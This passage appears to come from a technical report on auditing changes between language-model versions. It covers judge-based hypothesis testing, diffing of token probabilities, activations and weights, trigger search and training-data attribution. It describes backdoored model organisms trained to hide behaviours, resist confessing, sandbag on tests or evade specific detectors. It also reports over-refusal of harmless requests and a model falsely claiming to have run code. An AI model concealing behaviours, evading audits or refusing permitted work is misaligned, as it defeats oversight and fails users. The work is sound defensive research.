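The reader can also misinterpret an answer without the prompt. "Yes, you should do it" is harmless after a question about helping a friend but not after one about hurting a friend. Kempf and colleagues therefore gave the reader both the prompt and the answer, but counted only the features active in the answer.

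### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues test a hypothesis by showing a judge both models' answers to a new prompt, in random order. The judge picks the answer that shows the behaviour more strongly, or neither. Two figures summarise its choices:

frequency = prompts where the judge picks either answer / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it picks the expected model's answer / prompts where it picks either answer

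Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Frequency includes prompts where either model showed the behaviour more than the other, so it is not the rate at which one model shows the behaviour.

Jiang and colleagues used a single score, the difference between the rates at which a judge found the behaviour in each set of answers. For a judge that compares pairs, the equivalent is frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time.

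Results from the model fine-tuned on risky financial advice show why accuracy and frequency should be kept separate. The hypothesis that it gave "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice had 100% accuracy but only 3.4% frequency: the judge saw a difference on 17 of the 500 test prompts and picked the fine-tuned model every time. The hypothesis that its answers were shorter had 94.2% accuracy and 82.6% frequency. Sorting by frequency, or by the combined score, would have put shorter answers far above harmful advice. Auditors should also sort by severity, and collect more answers on the subjects where a rare but serious behaviour appeared.

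For the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the preview version used more tables. The language-model method described this as a way to present "organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method identified pipe and hyphen characters. The language-model method's hypothesis had 96.5% accuracy and 11.4% frequency. A pattern search supports it, having found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview version's. Another search found that the share of answers with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. But across all the hypotheses about Gemini, average accuracy was only 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the autoencoder method, so many of the others poorly predicted which version wrote an answer.

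Neither method was clearly better overall. Jiang and colleagues had found that their autoencoder method revealed larger differences than language models did, at between half and an eighth of the cost. Kempf and colleagues found that an improved language-model method performed about as well as the autoencoder method on accuracy and frequency. It also detected the shorter answers, which the autoencoder method missed. The autoencoder method was better at detecting small details of formatting and wording, so an auditor who can afford both methods has reason to use both.

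### One hypothesis from proposal to verdict

Suppose an auditor compares two models' answers to 1,000 prompts, and a language model lists the differences. A program groups 46 descriptions that concern urgency, such as "tells the user to buy now". Of these, 37 are about the audited model and 9 are about the reference model. That is an 80% majority, so the group becomes the hypothesis that the audited model recommends acting at once more often than the reference model does.

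The auditor tests this and 39 other hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The table shows the invented results for two of them:

| Hypothesis about the audited model | Judge picks audited | Judge picks reference | Neither | Frequency | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends acting at once | 45 | 15 | 440 | 12% | 75% | 0.00007 |
| Has a more formal tone | 215 | 185 | 100 | 80% | 54% | 0.07 |

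Each p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would favour the audited model at least this strongly. The audited model leads by 30 prompts in both rows, so the combined score is the same, but 30 is a much bigger lead out of 60 than out of 400. With 40 hypotheses, the strictest Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The first hypothesis passes even that threshold, while the second fails because its p-value is above 0.05, the loosest threshold.

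Another hypothesis that passed is that the audited model discourages further research before a decision. The judge makes the same choice with either hypothesis on 50 of the same 60 prompts, so the auditor merges the two.

Finally, the auditor reads the 60 pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer, and rejects nine, mostly exercise plans in which "start today" is only encouragement. In the remaining 51 pairs, the audited model is the one recommending immediate action in 39 and the other model in 12. The auditor can report that the audited model recommends immediate action more often, but not whether its advice is worse. The two models differ in this way on about one general prompt in ten, and the audited model is the one recommending immediate action in about three quarters of those cases.

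### When the judge is wrong

A blinded judge that makes random mistakes will mostly hide real differences. A more serious problem is a judge that separates the models for a reason other than the one in the hypothesis. If the audited model writes shorter answers and the judge associates short answers with confidence, the hypothesis "is more confident" may pass even if only the length has changed. Passing shows that the models differ and that the description helps the judge tell them apart, but not that the description is correct.

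A long hypothesis can score well because one of its claims is true, even when several others are false. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses often combine several differences. One described how the distilled model answered statements about narcissism, and its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75 when they cut it down to its main point. Auditors should split a long hypothesis into single claims and test each one on new answers.

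A judge may also be unable to check a hypothesis. In Kempf and colleagues' study, the hypothesis that the financial-advice model often made up facts had 71% accuracy. However, the judge was instructed to use only the texts provided, so it could notice contradictions but had no proper way to check facts. Someone would have to look up a sample of the model's claims before reporting this as a finding.

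The results can depend on which model judges the hypotheses. Pope and colleagues replaced their discriminator, a Qwen model, with a Gemini model and with GPT-5-nano. All three ranked distillation as the largest change and unlearning as the smallest. For unlearning, however, ten hypotheses passed with Qwen, one with Gemini and two with GPT-5-nano. Qwen may be better at this task, but the evidence for side effects of unlearning depends heavily on using it as the judge.

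The order of the answers can also influence a judge. Random ordering stops this from favouring one model. Dunlap and colleagues go further by asking each judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and recording a tie if the judge's choice changes. They also use two judges and drop any difference on which the judges barely agree.

The Mann–Whitney test can't correct for reused prompts either, because it treats all answers as independent. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, or about 54 per context, and Pope and colleagues tested each hypothesis on 120 to 400 answers in the real cases. Many of those answers must have shared a question, so the test's p-values may be too low.

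### What the prompts leave out

The model that assumed its user was a woman did so when asked what to wear to a wedding. But when Kempf and colleagues had another model rate their 1,000 WildChat prompts, only 57 seemed likely to reveal the assumption. They collected 200 answers to each of the 57 from both the original and the fine-tuned model. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the two rates did not differ significantly. A larger set of 513 especially suitable prompts gave the same result.

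The judge was also unreliable on this question. Two answers about packing for Morocco both used the phrase "especially for women" when advising modest clothing, but the judge decided that only one assumed a female user. Even with better prompts, the judge's inconsistency might have hidden a difference this subtle. Methods that use token probabilities, such as *Diff Mining* (2026), or methods that use the model's internals may find changes that rarely appear in its answers.

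Instructions and settings also narrow the search. Pope and colleagues told GPT-5 to focus on content more than style or formatting, and cut answers off at 112 tokens. Their procedure could easily have missed the tables in Gemini's answers, or a conclusion that had moved to the end of a long answer.

One alternative to a fixed prompt bank is an AI agent that writes its own prompts. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that can question both models for up to ten rounds, with up to five answers per prompt from each. Among other things, the agent found that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of short stories "Elias Thorne". The agent rarely reported a difference when comparing a model with itself, a control that every automatic method should include.

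The agent also failed to find the assumption that the user was female. It found many other differences from the original model, including shorter answers and fewer reminders that the model was an AI. Google DeepMind attributes this more to the model organism than to the agent, because the fine-tuning had caused side effects that were easier to notice than the intended behaviour. That is a fair point about the test, but an auditor could also miss an important change among obvious ones in a real update.

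### Estimating what was missed

Frequency, accuracy and the false discovery rate describe only the hypotheses a method produced, not the differences it missed. An empty or short list is therefore weak evidence that little has changed. There are three partial checks, and each measures something different.

The first check is to compare the list of differences with one made by people. Dunlap and colleagues tested their method against an earlier study in which 200 annotators had compared answers from people and from ChatGPT. The method found most of the differences on the annotators' list. It missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts and that ChatGPT kept strictly to the question while people changed the subject. The annotators may have missed differences too, so this check shows only how the method compares with people.

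Planting changes gives a firmer answer, but only for the kinds of change planted. Google DeepMind gave one model hidden instructions that applied only to certain prompts, such as answering in French when a prompt was under 30 words long. The agent often worked out what had changed, but was worse at working out which prompts triggered the change. Rare triggers should be harder to find. In one run, a spelling mistake in the prompt triggered British spelling. None of the agent's 50 starting prompts contained a spelling mistake, and the agent reported only an unrelated difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?". An auditor can plant changes of several sizes in the reference model's answers and report the smallest one that the method recovers.

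The last check uses a classifier trained to identify which model wrote an answer. Dunlap and colleagues could identify the model with 80% accuracy using only the differences they had described. If a classifier with access to the full text reached 95% on the same answers, the list would be missing something that separates the models. Dunlap and colleagues return to the pairs that their descriptions fail to separate and ask the language model for further differences. They usually run three rounds in all, and found that new differences no longer helped much after three to five rounds. The remaining gap doesn't measure importance, because it could come from a harmless punctuation habit, and a dangerous behaviour in one answer out of a thousand would barely affect it.

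## Comparing token probabilities, activations and weights

A model can have a tendency that almost never shows in its answers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a small Qwen model to bring up whales only when a prompt contained a secret phrase. Without the phrase, it mentioned whales in 0% of its answers, so an auditor could not have found the tendency by reading them. The training also raised the scores of whale-related tokens on ordinary web text, but not by enough for them to appear in the answers. "Whale" was the token whose score rose most often.

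An auditor with access to both models' token probabilities, activations or weights can look for such changes directly. Log-probability tracking shows that a model has changed. The methods below also suggest how it has changed, by producing completions, tokens or features that the auditor can read and then test on new prompts.

Access to a model's internals helps less if the auditor doesn't compare the model with its original version. In AuditBench, a run succeeds if any of an agent's ten guesses about a model's hidden behaviour is right. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and that the best tool, which also needed only outputs, raised this to 58.0%. They also tried five tools that read or altered the model's activations, none of which compared the model with its original version. On the easiest group of models, these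 tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points.

### Perplexity differencing

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a given model. For a text y of T tokens:

perplexity(y) = exp( −(1/T) × the sum of log p(each token | the tokens before it) )

If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Perplexity differencing ranks texts by how much lower their perplexity is under the audited model:

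D(y) = perplexity_reference(y) − perplexity_audited(y)

The auditor takes about 10,000 three-token fragments from general text, such as web pages and code. The audited model continues each fragment for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The auditor then calculates both perplexities for every completion and reads the completions with the largest D.

Here are three invented completions. The typical probability is the geometric mean over the tokens, and perplexity is 1 divided by it:

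| Completion | Typical probability, audited | Typical probability, reference | Perplexity, audited | Perplexity, reference | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop opens at nine and closes at five | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| New AI laws would only punish honest companies | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 20 | 17.5 |
| Gravel hums beneath the purple accountant | 0.10 | 0.08 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

The sentence about AI laws ranks first. The sentence about gravel is stranger, but it is almost as improbable under the audited model as under the reference model. Ranking by subtraction can mislead, though. A completion with perplexities of 80 and 100 would have a D of 20 and rank above the sentence about AI laws, even though its perplexity is similar under both models. The ratio is therefore worth checking too.

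The method's developers tried it on 76 model organisms with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. For the vast majority, the highest-ranked completions revealed the trained behaviour, sometimes even when it was meant to appear only after a trigger. On AuditBench, an agent that could read these completions succeeded 73% of the time on average. The results were nearly as good when the reference model came from an unrelated family, so the method can work without the original model.

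It also failed to reveal deliberate underperformance in models trained to underperform on tests. In one of these models, it instead found a decoy habit, the overuse of double negatives. For the model that assumes its user is a woman, none of the top 100 completions clearly showed the assumption.

### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* describes a method that compares the audited model's next-token scores with a reference model's, without needing the audited model to write anything. Both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each position, the auditor subtracts the reference model's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) for every possible next token from the audited model's, and keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increases. The auditor then ranks tokens by how often they made this list across all 30,000 positions.

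If the rises were random, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear on the list at about 0.1% of positions. The researchers tested a Llama model that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. "AI" appeared on the list at about 60% of positions, "Kotlin" at 15% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. One false belief concerned code in the Kotlin programming language, and another was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The researchers matched the top tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

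However, they could see the list of beliefs. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would know to ask for recipes, but not what to look for in them. The words also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and maths problems produced "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

A variant of the method groups tokens whose scores rise in the same places. The researchers applied it to a model trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments. One group was about baking and another about scripts. A third consisted of word fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents.

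Unlike log-probability tracking, Diff Mining needs scores for the whole vocabulary. Both models must also divide text into tokens the same way. This is usually true of a model and its fine-tuned copy, but not of models from different companies.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare the two models' activations at a layer halfway through the network. Both models read the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each position j, the researchers calculate:

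δⱼ = the average, over all texts, of (activation in the audited model − activation in the reference model)

The result is a long list of numbers, which they translate into text in two ways. They can convert it into the tokens it most strongly promotes. They can also steer the audited model by adding a multiple of the list to its activations while it answers unrelated questions. They steered a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training data made up of lists of numbers, and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The steered answer began with an offer of a "cozy cat coffee".

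The tests covered 33 model organisms based on seven models. An agent using GPT-5 saw these results and could send up to five prompts to both models. Another agent saw ordinary answers instead and could send up to 50 prompts. A grader then marked each agent's description of the training from 1 to 5:

| Agent | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
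| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is not demanding, because for a model trained on false facts about baking, the agent only had to identify the topic. Twenty of the 33 organisms were trained on false facts, with the same five sets used across four models. The gap between the agents is still large, and the first agent reached a grade of 2 for 82% of organisms without sending any prompts.

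### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once, with a single set of features that rebuilds both models' activations. Each feature has a list of numbers for each model, dᴬ and dᴮ, which sets what it contributes to rebuilding that model's activations. The lengths of these lists show whether the feature belongs mainly to one model:

share for model A = length of dᴬ / (length of dᴬ + length of dᴮ)

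If the lengths are 9 and 1, the share is 0.9, and the feature belongs mostly to model A. If they are equal, the share is 0.5 and the models use the feature equally.

Training favours shared features because they help reconstruct both models' activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves some features for each model in advance. On artificial data with known differences, this recovered more of the features unique to one model, but usually also produced more false positives.

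They compared released models instead of model organisms. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature made the model's answers about subjects such as Tiananmen Square more or less like propaganda. When they compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls copyright refusals. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

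The copyright feature is better evidence than the political ones that crosscoders can reveal something unexpected, because earlier work had already led the researchers to look for political features. Most features that seemed exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers found the useful ones by screening automatically generated descriptions of the features for anything concerning, then testing the features they had flagged. The results also varied across five training runs, with the Communist Party feature appearing in all of them and the American one in four.

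Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different companies, but their method struggled to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is a bigger problem for a drift audit. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also reports that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect subtle changes from fine-tuning, and proposes a version designed to detect them.

### Weight differences

An auditor with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other without choosing any prompts. This is useful because, as *Watch the Weights* points out, comparing activations usually requires text similar to the training data, which an auditor looking for an unknown threat doesn't have.

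The difference between two weight matrices has too many numbers to read directly. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into simple parts, from strongest to weakest:

W_audited − W_reference = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

SVD splits the difference between each weight matrix and its counterpart in the reference model into parts. Each part responds to one input pattern, v, and produces one output pattern, u, with strength σ. SVD rank truncation adds only the strongest part of each matrix's difference to the reference model. If a difference has two parts, with strengths 5 and 1, the stronger part makes up 25/26, or 96%, of the squared size of the change. The auditor then asks the resulting model about its own habits, hoping that the strongest parts contain the hidden behaviour and that the effects of training against confessing are in the parts left out.

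The blog post *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* describes a test of this idea on AuditBench. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When asked about its habits, the complete model replied that it hedged too much, while the truncated one replied that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations. The method succeeded in 85% to 98% of attempts on models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but in only 18% to 38% on models trained on demonstrations. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Sheshadri and colleagues, because the blog post's agent was GPT-5, which saw answers to 15 fixed questions, while theirs was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could choose its own questions.

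The gap between the two groups may exist because the document-trained models already confessed more often before any training against confessing (59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the others). Removing that training can't make a model describe a habit it was never able to describe. There is also no direct evidence that SVD separates the behaviour from the concealment. When the researchers tried the method on a model with 52 false beliefs, keeping only the strongest component revealed none of them, and keeping two or three components revealed three beliefs.

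*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the same split between document-trained and demonstration-trained models. It also describes adversarial decoding, which exaggerates the differences between two models' token scores to expose tokens that training had suppressed. The method performed about as well as truncation, and it can work without the original model by using a reference model with a safety prompt instead.

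Weight differences are easy to misread because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to change some of the same directions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks tokens by how strongly the weight difference acts on them. The rankings from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method recovered a hidden trigger only after comparing the suspect model with several harmless fine-tunes of the same base.

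Weight differences did poorly in another test of backdoor detection. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.456 for an SVD-based method, slightly worse than guessing. The paper proposes a rival method, which scored 0.721, so this may not have been the most favourable test of SVD.

STIFLE also works with weight updates, but it needs several datasets from the same teacher. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) instead trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. So far this method has been demonstrated in two proof-of-concept settings.

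### Testing the methods on the same models

Researchers have tested most of these methods only on different models and with different scores, so it is hard to tell which works best. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several of them on the same five planted behaviours, such as bringing up whales, in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each method used the audited and reference models, but not the trigger, to rank 72,558 tokens. Its score was the highest rank it gave to any word naming the behaviour.

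The researchers trained one behaviour in two ways and made a harder-to-detect version of every model, which gave 12 settings. The strongest method used SVD on the weight differences and estimated how each direction would affect the model's final output. It placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The table shows the rank of the best whale-related word, including for two further versions of that model built to hide from weight comparisons:

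| Method | Original model | Built to hide from outputs and activations | Built to hide from weight comparisons (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 and 1 |
| Activation Difference Lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 and 4 |
| Best weight-based method | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |

No method did well in every column, so an auditor who suspects deliberate concealment should compare the weights as well as either the outputs or the activations. The comparison is less fair to the Activation Difference Lens, because the researchers left out the steering and the agent.

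Each behaviour also had a control, a model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. For one model that complied with harmful requests after a trigger, the best method ranked words about refusal near the top, but it ranked them just as high for the control. The method had therefore detected that training affected refusals, without detecting that a trigger could switch them off.

The scores also overstate how easy an audit would be. They depend on knowing which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to pick "whale" out of a list of unrelated tokens. The planted examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and the researchers did not test smaller shares.

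### Do the traces exist outside model organisms?

The main objection to this evidence is that most of it comes from models trained on narrow data. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always shifting towards baking, even at the start of an unrelated text. Minder and colleagues found evidence of this by removing the shift from three models. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that they had overfitted, or learned their training examples too closely.

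Mixing ordinary data into the training set weakens the trace in activation differences. Minder and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents containing false facts and added varying amounts of general web text. Adding one web text for every ten documents substantially reduced the trace. With equal numbers of documents and web texts, no agent using the activation differences had an average score above 2 out of 5. Some of this loss came from weaker learning. In a small Llama model, the trace disappeared with the least web text added, but the model had also learned the false facts less well.

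Diff Mining works better than the Activation Difference Lens when the training data is diluted with web text. In tests on a small Qwen model trained on false facts about baking, it found more relevant tokens at every mixture, up to two web texts per document, and its agent also scored higher at each one. These results are encouraging, but they come from one set of facts in one model, and commercial training data is far more varied than a two-part mixture.

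The results for broader training are weaker still. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, and only a partial trace in models adapted to a particular field. Chat training changes a model's behaviour greatly, so this method can miss a large change spread over many subjects.

A narrow batch of data within a larger update may be easier to find. Minder and colleagues also compared models fine-tuned on false facts with the base models, so the difference included all the chat training. Their agent identified the false facts about as well as before. However, the narrow training came last, and the result might not hold if other training stages followed it.

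When Diff Mining compared a Llama model with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Perplexity differencing between Qwen3-4B and its base model turned up completions about Chinese law and regulation, but the same bias did not appear in the other Qwen models tested. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model came to recognise tests. These cases show that the methods can detect real changes from post-training, but nobody has a complete list of what changed in these released models, so it is impossible to calculate a detection rate.

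Donoway and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a different method on apparent emotional distress in a Gemma model and on a Qwen model's habit of claiming to have run code when it could not. Nobody had deliberately trained either behaviour into the models. They fine-tuned between 3% and 25% of a model's weights on the suspected behaviour, which then appeared more strongly in models that already had the tendency. Fine-tuning too many weights removed the difference between models with the tendency and those without. The auditor must also already suspect a particular behaviour, so the method is better for checking a hypothesis than for finding one.

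Auditors can measure how much dilution their method tolerates. They can fine-tune copies of the reference model on a known behaviour, mix in more ordinary data each time, and report the highest proportion of ordinary data at which the method still detects the behaviour. They should also check that each copy still shows the behaviour, because otherwise there is nothing for the method to detect.

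## Finding what triggers a behaviour and which data caused it

A behaviour that appears only on certain prompts can be common on those prompts but very rare overall. Suppose a model disputes correct sums 90% of the time when users phrase the question in one particular way, and one general prompt in 2,000 has that phrasing. The model then makes the mistake in 0.045% of its answers to general prompts, and a bank of 1,000 such prompts has only a 39% chance of including one with that phrasing. The auditor therefore has to search for the trigger, which is the feature of a prompt that sets off the behaviour. Knowing the trigger also makes it easier to find the training data responsible.

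### How SURF searches for failures

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). Developers assemble the data for later training stages from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A model may learn to link that behaviour to an accidental feature of the chunk's prompts, such as formal vocabulary. SURF searches for the resulting failures and needs only the model's outputs.

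The auditor first writes a rubric that describes the behaviour and explains when it is inappropriate. Under Murray and colleagues' rubric for wrongly contradicting the user, denying that John F. Kennedy was assassinated is a severe violation, a pedantic correction is a moderate one, and correcting a false claim is not a violation.

SURF also needs a long list of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues had a language model extract theirs from the fine-tuning prompts of Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The search then repeats five steps:

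1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. Do this about 360 times.
2. Collect the audited model's answer to each prompt.
3. Have an LLM judge score each answer against the rubric from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means an unambiguous failure.
4. Add the results to a buffer and keep only the highest-scoring ones.
5. Recalculate the chance of drawing each attribute.

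In the first round, every attribute is equally likely. After that, the weight of attribute a is:

w(a) = the sum of the scores of all prompts in the buffer that have attribute a

The chance of drawing an attribute is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. Suppose there are three attributes and the buffer holds three prompts. After the first round it contains a yes-or-no question about arithmetic (score 90), a yes-or-no question about cooking (40) and another cooking prompt (10). In the second round, a new yes-or-no question about arithmetic scores 80 and replaces the prompt that scored 10:

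| | Yes-or-no question | Arithmetic | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in round 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Weight after round 1 | 90 + 40 = 130 | 90 | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| Chance in round 2 | 48% | 33% | 19% |
| Weight after round 2 | 90 + 40 + 80 = 210 | 90 + 80 = 170 | 40 |
| Chance in round 3 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Because the formula adds scores instead of averaging them, an attribute found in ten prompts that score 50 outweighs one found in four prompts that score 100. A single search can therefore concentrate on one common kind of failure and miss others. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 separate searches of up to 20 rounds each, or up to 108,000 prompts for one behaviour in one model. Even then, SURF is unlikely to find a trigger that none of its attributes describes, such as a secret phrase.

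### What the search found

Murray and colleagues searched seven models, most of them from late 2025, for five behaviours. The table shows the percentage of the 75 results from each search that violated the rubric:

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
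| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These rates cover only prompts that SURF selected because they caused failures, so they don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. GPT-5.1's 100% means that it refused all 75 selected prompts without good reason. The rates are also a poor basis for ranking models, because Opus 4.5's 1% could mean either that it rarely refuses harmless requests or that the search missed the ones it does refuse.

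SURF examines one model at a time, so to audit for drift, the auditor should run the search on both the reference model and the audited model, then give all the prompts it finds to both. Both models should generate new responses to these prompts, so that the responses used to select the prompts do not bias the comparison.

Murray and colleagues checked whether the failures would recur. They took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, wrote 20 variations of each prompt and collected 100 answers to each variation. Except in the mathematics search, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, and rewording the prompts lowered it only slightly. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the Claude models' failures but did not eliminate them. An auditor who searches through the API without a system prompt may therefore find problems that few users of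 the finished product would see.

In one very simple failure, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the question "Is 5+8=13?" with "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." It rejected most small sums phrased this way, but often accepted those where the two numbers were equal or one was double the other. Murray and colleagues then tried many wordings of another sum, 20 times each. Haiku answered "no" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error. An auditor who tried only the second wording would have missed it.

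### Tracing a failure with TURF

OpenAI could trace its models' mentions of goblins with a keyword search, but a trigger such as formal language has no single keyword. Murray and colleagues' second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), takes one failing prompt and its answer, then searches the training data for a matching pattern. They used it on Tülu 3 because Ai2 has published the model's training data, including about 940,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

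First, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. A program sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups by meaning, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together. TURF then takes four steps:

1. One judge describes the failing answer without seeing the rubric. A second judge, which does see it, picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure.
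2. For each of these, a program finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers.
3. The program looks up the prompts that go with those answers and counts how often each group of prompt descriptions occurs.
4. It matches the failing prompt's own descriptions to the groups. The description whose group has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. TURF gave "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" a count of 831 out of 1,000. Word frequencies in the training data support the link between formal language and code. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

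Auditors should compare each count with the group's share of the whole dataset, a baseline that TURF does not include. A group that covers half of all training prompts would get a count of about 500 whatever the behaviour. A low count can also be strong evidence. Tülu 3 sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models. The suspected trigger, a question about who created an AI model, had a count of only 212. But just 220 of the 940,000 examples teach Tülu 3 who made it, so 212 is far more than chance would produce.

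### From a trigger to a retrained model

Murray and colleagues traced one failure to its cause in the training data. When a user asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 replied that he did not invent it. The training data includes about 250 questions in the same form that credit an invention to the wrong person, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and each answer corrects the user. These examples come from coconot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to challenge false premises. Even if all 250 answers were accurate, they would still teach the wrong lesson, because a model can get them all right by rejecting any question in this form.

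To test this explanation, Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples and different numbers of properly answered questions about true inventions. Using fewer false claims or more true ones made the models less likely to deny true inventions. Leaving out the rest of coconot also lowered the rate, so the 250 examples were not the only cause. All the models still corrected over 90% of false claims, so the fix did not remove the behaviour the developers wanted. However, these models had only supervised fine-tuning. In other tests, Tülu 3's later training stages strengthened some accidental links and weakened others.

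An auditor can test a trigger without retraining the model by adding it to ordinary prompts. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of answers use a Python algebra library that Tülu 3 cannot run. Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning. The model's use of the library rose by 50% and its accuracy fell. This shows that LaTeX triggers the behaviour, but only retraining could show that this dataset taught it.

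### Ranking examples by their activations

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a harmful behaviour that Olmo 2 7B had acquired by accident during DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)".

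Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 on which only the later checkpoint complied, and only when the request included a formatting instruction. They then calculated two kinds of vector from a layer of the earlier checkpoint:

b = the average, over the 150 requests, of (activations for the later checkpoint's answer − activations for the earlier checkpoint's answer)

e = activations for a training pair's preferred answer − activations for its rejected answer

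The first vector represents the change in behaviour, and the second represents what one training pair teaches. The method ranks the pairs by cosine similarity:

similarity = (b · e) / (length of b × length of e)

The cosine similarity of b and e is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. If b is (3, 4) and e is (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels changes e to (−4, −3) and the similarity to −0.96.

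The real scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected answer refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs it was the other way round. Xiao and Aranguri then changed the training data in three ways, repeated the DPO stage each time and measured harmful answers to 120 requests from real users:

| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
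|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

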